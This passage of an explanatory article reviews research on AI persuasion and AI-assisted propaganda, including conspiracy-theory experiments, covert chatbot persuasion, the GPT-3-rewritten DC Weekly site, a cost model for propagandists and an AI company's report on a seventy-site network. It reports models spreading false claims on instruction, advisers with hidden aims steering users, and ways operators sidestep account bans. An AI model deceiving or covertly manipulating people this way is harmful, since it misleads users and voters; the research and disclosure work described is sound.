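| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for a false theory as arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards made no real difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok changed people's beliefs somewhat more when arguing for the theory, while Gemini changed them somewhat more when arguing against it.

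The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory tended to make many people slightly more inclined to believe it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to more or less give it up.

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude complied 97% of the time, although newer Claude models refused most requests for political propaganda in *InfoOps Bench*.

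When promoting conspiracy theories, Claude raised belief the most, even though it made false claims 41% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

Participants did not seem to penalise the chatbot for misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and said they had learned more from it. They already half believed the theory, so a chatbot that agreed with it may have seemed more helpful. However, in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, the chatbots that argued against the theories received better ratings, so this finding is uncertain.

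People who trusted AI more changed their minds more easily in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age and political views made no reliable difference.

### Corrections and public posts

After the final questions, the team told participants who had heard the case for their theory that the chatbot had probably given them false information. GPT-4o then rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, rose to 99% after the first conversation, and ended at 10% after the second.

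This is encouraging, but few people who are misled online receive such a correction. The correction in these experiments came within minutes, dealt with the exact claims each person had heard, and followed an admission that the chatbot had misled them. Participants gave their last rating immediately afterwards, so the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, or whether the correction's effect lasted.

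In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. True claims had a clear advantage on this measure. Among participants who heard the case against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, each raised the share willing to support it publicly by less than 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

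Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. They report that arguments against the theories affected posting 28 times as much as arguments for them, but this ratio includes GPT-5.2's refusals. In conversations where the models did as instructed, the ratio was about three to one. Nobody published anything, so the result concerns what people said they would do.

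### Telling the model to use only true claims

The third experiment repeated the second, except that the instructions now required GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. When it promoted the theory, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by more than half. Its arguments against the theory worked about as well as before.

Part of the drop came from the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o still had 64% of the effect it had when it could lie.

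A model can therefore mislead people with true statements. For example, it might accurately describe secret experiments that a government once ran on its citizens, and leave the reader to conclude that the government is running such experiments now. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find little to correct.

The instruction also protects people only if the chatbot's operator wants it to be truthful, and a propagandist would leave it out. Even a well-meaning operator cannot rely on instructions alone. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, gave GPT-4o a standing instruction not to produce propaganda and then asked it for some as a user would. A detection program classified 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. Further training considerably reduced the problem in another model, Llama 3.1. GPT-5.2's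 behaviour in the fourth experiment also suggests that developers can build in some resistance.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was much larger and looked for the causes of persuasion. The team had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, and the team compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

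| Change | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| A program picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 points |
| A program picks the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

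Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training could matter more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably equally large and differed only in post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was bigger than the gain the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

To make models more persuasive, the team also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one this model scored highest. This method let the small open model Llama 3.1 8B move opinion by about 9 points instead of 6, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could do something similar without a leading company's model, and so avoid its refusals. Training models to copy successful conversations was simpler but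 made no significant difference.

Personalisation mattered least, despite widespread fears that AI would tailor propaganda to each voter. The models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point, perhaps partly because any chatbot can already respond to what a person says. The experiment did not test a chatbot that has learned about someone over months of private conversations.

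### Many claims, some of them false

Telling the model to give facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values and deep canvassing, a method that relies on listening and sharing experiences, both did worse than that simple instruction.

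Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains why some strategies persuade more than others. When instructed to give facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across strategies, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions tested.

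*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the idea more directly. Chatbots tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and one version had to do so without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Of the participants who had leaned towards believing their theory, 5.7% ended up leaning against it after talking to that version, compared with 16.5% when the chatbot could argue normally. A chatbot that had to be brief made about a third fewer claims but persuaded people about as well as one that could argue normally. Facts help, but each extra one probably helps less once a conversation already contains a dozen or more.

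The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 study, 81% of all claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to give facts and 78% otherwise. This version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version. Picking the most persuasive replies lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were false, compared with an average of 16%.

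The evidence suggests that false claims were not what made the models persuasive. The number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the team controlled for the total number of claims. Telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive either. That test was weak, since the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, but the comparison between Claude and Gemini in the conspiracy experiments fits the same explanation. A model that has to produce many facts quickly probably runs out of well-documented ones and adds plausible guesses, much as a pretrained model guesses a birthday.

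### Debaters, canvassers and a charity

If the number of claims matters so much, a chatbot should have an advantage over people, who cannot type hundreds of words in a second. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with five groups of human persuaders. British participants discussed one of ten policy proposals by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion on a 0–100 scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

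| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

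The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the team limited the AI to replies about as long and as fast as the debaters', its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The AI's advantage therefore came from the length and speed of its replies, but the team changed both together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

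Accuracy seemed to matter little to the participants. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a condition was than the number of accurate claims. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that the other side had lied or made things up.

Text chat suits a language model very well. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared arguments, and they were talking to strangers. A doorstep canvasser or a friend sending a message might do better.

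A final experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Eighteen canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude can therefore affect what people do as well as what they say, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than setting up a monthly donation or changing a vote.

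In their 2025 experiment on tuition fees, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot moved opinion about as much as a video. Three members of that team, Chen, Kalla and Le, later tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), they reported that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

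### How long the effects last

One objection to the GPT-3 propaganda experiment was that readers might have repeated what they had just read without believing it. Follow-up surveys can partly address this objection. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month.

For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the AI's persuasion was therefore real, since participants who had only been repeating the chatbot's arguments or trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to show any effect so much later. The donation experiment had no detectable effect four and a half months later, when people received another £1 bonus.

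A campaign could try to make up for this by talking to people repeatedly, but these follow-ups cannot show whether that would work.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion over a longer period in a more natural setting. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave everyone a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their view.

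Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. (These points refer to the share of people giving a particular answer, so they are not comparable with average movements on a 0–100 scale.)

The most obvious reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up the subject, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The covert effect was about 9% of the open one. The result would be about the same if covert arguments worked as well as open ones but only one participant in eleven received a full conversation's worth of them. The average therefore cannot show whether covert arguments are weak or people rarely saw them.

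The open conversation had two other advantages. A chatbot that slips an argument into an answer about something else has room for only a few claims. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect was probably still fresh when the team measured attitudes, while some of the covert arguments may have been weeks old.

AI advisers seem able to persuade people strongly while hiding their aims. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published version. Around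 four-fifths or more of the people who used them in those scenarios still called them helpful. The participants had asked about the decision the adviser was trying to influence, which gave it every opportunity to steer them. Someone choosing between four fitness trackers in an experiment also has less reason to resist than someone with a settled political view.

Being open about persuasion can make it less effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions if they had been led to see it as politically biased. In *Just the Facts*, however, a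 warning made no detectable difference, perhaps because people find it easier to dismiss a political opinion than specific evidence about a conspiracy theory. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation had the larger effect despite any suspicion it aroused.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political argument. This reasoning is convincing for a general-purpose chatbot that waits for users to raise a subject, but less so for one that raises politics itself or for users who ask about politics every day. If a company's chatbot raised politics with all of its hundreds of millions of users, an average shift of 1 point could matter in a close election.

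### What paid conversations can and cannot show

Like the survey on GPT-3's propaganda, these experiments measure persuasion but not reach. They measure persuasion well because participants are randomly assigned to the persuasive chatbot, so the people who talk to it aren't just those already interested in its views.

Participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average, so the subject clearly held their interest once they had started. However, they had signed up for a survey, and in everyday life a political message has to compete with everything else on their phones.

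In the 2026 study, a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations this long would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also point out that content varies much more in audience size than in persuasiveness. A mildly persuasive post with a million readers can therefore change more minds than a very persuasive chatbot with a thousand users.

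Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasion measured in experiments has not appeared in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. Many covert campaigns barely find an audience, which would explain much of the gap between experiments and the real world.

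But the lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because an effect that shrinks to 2 points within months would be very hard to find in election results, where many other things change at once. Legitimate campaigns have also only begun to try AI persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

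The experiments apply most directly to people who choose to ask a chatbot about a subject. Someone who wants to know whether a conspiracy theory is true is already attentive, and may keep asking questions for ten minutes without being paid. GPT-5.2 would probably argue against the theory even if its operator had told it to argue in favor. With most of the other models in the conspiracy experiments, the answer would depend on the operator's instructions, which the user could not easily find out.

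## DC Weekly: a Russian-linked news site before and after it adopted GPT-3

DC Weekly was a real propaganda site, whereas in the persuasion experiments researchers decided what the models wrote and paid people to read it. The site looked like a right-leaning news outlet from Washington, and for more than two years its operators filled it with articles copied from elsewhere. On 20 September 2023 they began using GPT-3 to rewrite the articles instead, which let researchers compare the same site with and without a language model.

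### A newspaper with no reporters

According to its "About Us" page, DCWeekly.org had started as a weekly paper more than 20 years earlier. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, found that no such paper had existed and that none of the site's 17 listed journalists appeared to be real. The site used the face of the author Judy Batalion for both its senior political correspondent, "Jessica Devlin", and a colleague called "Mandy Lewis".

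The site had shared an internet address with several sites linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016. Dougan told the BBC that he had nothing to do with the network's websites, according to Ostiller in *Russia-based disinformation network linked to fake story about Zelenska's Bugatti purchase*. Then, in November 2026, hackers published files from his devices. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that the files include proofs of payment for running his fake websites. An associate regularly sent him these proofs in 2022 and 2023. Earlier media reports place the associate in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

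Most of DC Weekly's articles were real news or commentary. From late 2021 the operators copied about 400 a week, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the American right-wing site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the source's name with DC Weekly's. The replacement seems to have been automatic, because some articles introduced Jim Hoft, who founded The Gateway Pundit, as the founder of DC Weekly.

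The copied articles made the site look established, so that invented stories would look credible beside them. Linvill and Warren found twelve such invented stories between August and December 2023, nearly all aimed at Ukraine or its Western allies. They call the method narrative laundering, or hiding the source of a false story by passing it through other outlets. Each story began with a video or recording of a supposed witness or insider. News sites in Africa, the Middle East or elsewhere then reported it, and DC Weekly presented it to Americans as news. In one video, a woman said she had worked at Cartier in New York and seen Zelensky's wife spend $1.1 million there. The Italian news site Open discovered that she was a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg.

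### Zelensky's yachts

In November 2023 a supposed researcher claimed, in the only video on a YouTube channel, that President Zelensky had used two associates to buy yachts worth $75 million. The video's evidence was two sales contracts. Swann (2024) showed in *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts?* that they were forged. They carried a name that the yacht brokers' association had dropped in 2008, and both yachts were still for sale four months after the supposed purchases.

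A site called The Islander published the story on 21 November, the Senegalese site Senenews on 23 November and DC Weekly on 24 November. On 27 November the hosts of the American podcast *Redacted* repeated it. A post about it on X that month had more than 4 million views, according to the German broadcaster DW. Linvill and Warren counted more than 40,000 English-language posts about the story.

The story also reached Congress. According to a transcript in WNYC Studios' *Russia's Network of Ghost Journalists*, J.D. Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast in December what more spending on Ukraine was for: "So that one of Zelenskyy's ministers can buy a bigger yacht?" Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts* reports that Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene also used the story to argue against aid to Ukraine. Both already opposed further aid, so the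 story probably gave them a talking point without changing their votes.

Linvill and Warren think nobody can measure with confidence how much of this DC Weekly caused. The site had no social media accounts, and the most-viewed post they reproduce credited The Islander.

GPT-3's contribution is even less certain. On 31 August, three weeks before the switch to GPT-3, DC Weekly published a false story accusing Prince Andrew of abusing children in Ukraine, which also drew more than 40,000 posts. So the operators could reach a large audience without having GPT-3 rewrite the rest of their news. The three most successful stories account for nearly nine-tenths of all the posts Linvill and Warren counted, while six of the twelve stories drew fewer than 1,000 each. These are minimum counts, and the last few stories had only days or weeks to spread before the count.

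### What the leaked notes revealed

From 20 September, searching for a sentence from a DC Weekly news story no longer turned up the original. Many of the new articles still matched a Fox News story from about the same day, with the same facts and pictures but different wording. They averaged about 200 words and had a tidy introduction and a summary at the end.

In fewer than 1% of these articles, GPT-3 had added a note about its instructions, and the operators published the note with the article. One note from the first day listed OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author and said the views were not necessarily those of Fox News. The exact version of the model is uncertain, because a model produces text about itself by prediction, as it does any other text.

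Other notes showed that the instructions asked for a cynical tone about the American government and NATO. They also asked GPT-3 to make Republicans and Donald Trump look good and to make Democrats, Joe Biden, big corporations and drug companies look bad. GPT-3 followed these instructions even where they made no sense, so dozens of articles about the war between Israel and Hamas contained cynical remarks about big corporations and "pharma". On the first day, a report on a memorial ceremony became "Reflecting on 9/11: Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance". At least once, GPT-3 left the bias out and added a note saying that the article was neutral despite the instructions.

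Three notes gave the reasons a source article had scored 75 for importance. The articles were about alleged abuses by the tax authority, a threat to police officers and Republican hopes for the 2024 elections. Linvill and Warren conclude that the operators used a model to choose which Fox News stories to rewrite. This is likely, since there is little other reason to score them, but the notes don't show the cut-off or whether a person made the final choice.

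The notes also suggest that nobody read most of the articles before publication, because anyone who glanced at the last line would have seen the note.

### Did GPT-3 raise the site's output?

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) treated the switch as a natural experiment in *Generative propaganda*. The team, which included Linvill and Warren, downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analysed the 22,889 articles published from April to November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period.

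They used the busier part because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have made the increase look much larger. The dip also raises doubts about whether the switch caused the increase, because something had already changed at the site by August. The operators may have slowed down while they set up the new system, in which case the dip was part of the switch. Or they may have run short of money or staff, and whatever ended the shortage in September could also have increased output. The first of the twelve invented stories dates from the end of August too, so the site was taking on a new task at about that time.

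The team also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump at the moment of a change, and found a significant jump. This is good evidence that output rose at the switch, but it cannot separate the effect of GPT-3 from the effects of anything else that changed that week.

The operators also changed their sources. Before the switch, they relied on a few highly partisan sites, which Wack and colleagues describe as limited in number of articles and range of subjects. Afterwards they drew mostly on Fox News and Russian state media. They could have copied more articles from Fox News without AI, but readers could have traced the text, and Fox's ordinary news reports lacked the cynicism the operators wanted. Most likely, GPT-3 made more news usable by disguising the copied text and adding the slant. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other changes inside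 the operation, and they had no similar site that kept copying articles to compare it with.

DC Weekly may have used some AI even before it adopted GPT-3. Linvill and Warren found an article from May 2023 that looks like an abridged machine translation from Dutch.

### Measuring the range of topics

Wack and colleagues also asked whether the site covered more subjects after the switch. They used a program that groups words into topics and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. They settled on 28 topics for each period and calculated every article's entropy, which measures how evenly it is spread across them:

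H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, and so on. Suppose there are only two topics, crime and politics, and we use natural logarithms. An article entirely about crime has an entropy of 0. An article that is 90% crime and 10% politics has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two topics.

The average entropy rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, a factor of about 1.55, though Wack and colleagues call this almost twice as high. With two topics, the change would be like going from a 91.5%/8.5% split to an 83.5%/16.5% split. Entropy was higher after the switch for every number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

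However, the average measures how mixed the individual articles were, not how many subjects the site covered. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would have an average entropy of zero. Some of the rise could come from clumsy writing by GPT-3, since an article about Gaza that also includes complaints about drug companies counts as more mixed.

A second test, which is easier to interpret, used another program to score, on a scale of 0 to 1, how well certain descriptions fitted articles from June and October 2023.

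| Description | June (before) | October (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch, so any news site would have carried more international news that month. The war could also explain the increase in coverage of guns. But when Wack and colleagues controlled for how much each article discussed Israel and Ukraine, coverage of guns and crime still rose considerably, so the war is unlikely to explain the whole shift. The change of sources remains a good explanation. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or Fox News may have published more of them than RT and The Gateway Pundit. Wack and colleagues accept that the shift could have been an accident.

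### Were the rewritten articles as persuasive?

The operators might have gained little from GPT-3 if it had produced more articles but worse ones, so the team tested the articles using the survey design that Goldstein and colleagues had used for GPT-3's propaganda. They drew ten articles at random from each period, all about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so that the site's change in subjects would not affect the result. A sample of 880 American adults, balanced by age, gender and party, read articles from one period or the other, then rated how far they agreed with the main claim and how credible they found the website.

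Reading articles from either period substantially raised agreement with their claims, compared with not reading them. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the ones GPT-3 rewrote, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a p-value of 0.513. This implies a margin of error of about 0.036, so the survey was large enough to detect a modest loss of credibility. People were also no less willing to share the rewritten articles.

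People at RT, The Gateway Pundit and similar outlets had written most of the older articles, so this survey, like the first, compared human propaganda with text from GPT-3, and the result was much the same. It was more realistic in that the operators wrote the instructions themselves and the researchers picked articles at random. Like the earlier survey, it measured agreement only straight after reading. Asking people how far they agreed "with the author of the piece" may also have encouraged them to agree. Ten articles per period is a small sample of the site's output.

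### What a language model saves

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated how much a propagandist could save by having a model draft social media posts and a person check them. The cost of each usable post is:

cost = (w ÷ (a × L) + c) ÷ p

If the hourly wage is w and a person can write L posts an hour, a human-written post costs w ÷ L. A person can check drafts a times as fast as they can write posts. Running the model costs c per draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by p accounts for the drafts the checker throws away.

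Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Studies of programmers with AI assistants suggested that checking is between 2 and 10 times as fast as writing. At the middle of these ranges, paying a person to write a post costs about 36 cents, and paying them to check a draft costs about 6 cents. The model adds about 1 cent, so each draft costs about 7 cents. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs a little over 9 cents, 74% less than a post written by a person.

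The table keeps the middle values for everything except the speed of checking and the share of usable drafts.

| Speed of checking | Usable drafts needed to break even | Saving if 25% are usable | Saving if 75% are usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast as writing | 53% | None (costs more than double) | 30% |
| 6 times as fast | 19% | 22% | 74% |
| 10 times as fast | 13% | 49% | 83% |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the full ranges instead of using the middle values. On average, a model paid for itself once about 25% of its drafts were usable. With 75% usable, the propagandist saved just over two-thirds of the writing cost, or about $3 million on 10 million posts, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. GPT-3 was well above the break-even point in the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, where 16 of its 18 articles made the intended claim.

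Musser also estimated how much a company could raise these costs by closing propagandists' accounts. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers partly so that it could do this. Opening a new account might take a worker between half an hour and two hours. Human writing would become cheaper only if the company had about a 4% chance of catching each draft. If a downloadable model were almost as good, with 70% of its drafts usable instead of 75%, the propagandist would switch to it long before switching to human writing. Monitoring could then add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

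### Does cheaper writing mean more propaganda?

GPT-3 must have made each DC Weekly article slightly more expensive, because the site had been copying its everyday news, which costs next to nothing, instead of paying anyone to write it. The simplest argument that language models will lead to more propaganda is that if writing costs fall by two-thirds, a propagandist can publish three times as much for the same money. DC Weekly's 2.4-fold increase seems to fit that argument only by coincidence, since the site had no such writing costs to cut.

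Rewriting articles with GPT-3 made the text hard to trace and cost almost as little as copying it, because the operators seem to have skipped the human check that accounts for most of the cost in Musser's model. In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token for text from GPT-4 and about a thirtieth of that for GPT-3.5. A 200-word article is about 270 tokens, so GPT-3.5 could have written 10,000 of them for about $5, plus the cost of processing the original articles. A person earning $5.47 an hour and rewriting two articles an hour would have cost about $27,000 for the same number.

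Models as capable as the GPT-4 of 2023 now cost a small fraction of what it did then, but this adds little to a propagandist's savings. In the example with a 74% saving, a free model would raise the saving only to 78%, because the checker's wages would stay the same. Making every draft usable would raise it to 81%. Publishing everything unread would save 97%, and doing so becomes less risky for the propagandist as models become more reliable.

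Cheaper writing also increases a campaign's output only if writing is what limits it. Musser points out that running a large network of fake accounts without detection is hard and can cost more than writing the posts. Each of DC Weekly's invented stories needed a recording and outlets willing to publish the story, and GPT-3's rewriting provided neither. The site may also have had little to save on wages. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) concludes from Dougan's hacked messages that he received almost no money for his work.

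Easily generated text probably did more to increase the number of websites. A new site needs hundreds of articles before it looks like a newspaper, and a model can supply them within days. According to Wack and colleagues, the operators quickly set up several similar sites after the BBC exposed DC Weekly. By May 2024, Dougan's network had 167 sites posing as local news outlets, according to NewsGuard's *Details of Burgeoning Network of Kremlin Propagandist* (2024). Exposure is a much weaker deterrent when a site is so easy to replace. But a new site starts without readers, and experts told the BBC that many of the network's stories got only a few views.

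## Influence operations that AI companies exposed in 2026

Researchers learned what instructions DC Weekly's operators had given GPT-3 only because the operators published some of them by mistake. AI companies can learn more because they can look at what their customers ask a model to write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models, and OpenAI published its own cases in August and October. One of Anthropic's cases is a good test of what a nearly unlimited supply of articles can do for someone who starts without readers.

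### Seventy news sites and one advertising agency

Anthropic calls the operation GTG-54002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who misuse AI). The operation had about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms, each with a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and spread them. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

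The operators registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and then used a single Claude account to fill the sites. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site, under the names of invented journalists. Every request to Claude used the same format, which specified a set length and three or four links to other pages of the site and was meant to raise the site in search results. At the price Vykopal and colleagues estimated for ChatGPT in 2023, this much text would have cost about $75. Claude may have cost several times that, which would still be trivial for an advertising agency.

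Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' reports. The operators often had it rewrite the same report in opposite political directions for different audiences. In an invented example, a report on rising bus fares could become an attack on a wasteful left-wing council on one site and an attack on greedy private companies on another. The operators also added politics to nonpolitical stories and moved stories to unrelated countries.

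Anthropic concludes that the agency sold influence to whoever paid, because a propagandist with convictions would not argue for both sides. This is plausible, but Anthropic could not confirm who any of the customers were. The best clue to their identity is the sites' 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically took its government's side on mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of each other. But articles about the country make up under 4% of the total, so most of the output must have had some other purpose. It may have served other customers, made the sites look like real newspapers, or earned advertising money.

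The network used almost nine thousand articles and more than 300 fake accounts, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. Anthropic says it stopped the network before the sites could build an audience. That is a little generous, because the sites were already publishing on 11 September and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, which gave them at least eleven weeks. However, search engines can take longer than that to rank a new site well, and some people may have read the articles without liking or sharing anything.

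### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic rated GTG-54002 as Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the scale with the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Operations in Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread to outside communities | Tweets posing as grassroots support for Kenya's government |
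| Two | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it | GTG-54002; a Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia; an Iranian exile group's network |
| Three | Several platforms, with spread to real communities on them | Three Iranian state institutions; invented news for rural Bangladesh; a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
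| Four | Beyond social media, into news outlets or broadcasting | A radio operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | None |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence | None |

The ninth operation, at Russian state media, has no rating.

The scale is useful because it separates how much an operation publishes from how far its content spreads, but it does not measure audience size or persuasion. It can rank a false story that one famous person shares above a video that a million ordinary people watch.

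Companies also seem to apply the categories differently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. OpenAI put an earlier operation at the low end of Category Two for similar reasons, since it was active on several platforms but got little pickup from real people. Even within one company, a rating can rest on weak evidence. OpenAI rated the operation behind an outlet called Newstop Africa Category Three in 2024, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. By August 2025 the outlet's main X account had 172 followers, although its YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total. A difference of one category therefore means little, but a difference between Category Two and Category Four or Five is harder to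 dismiss.

### Outlets that already had an audience

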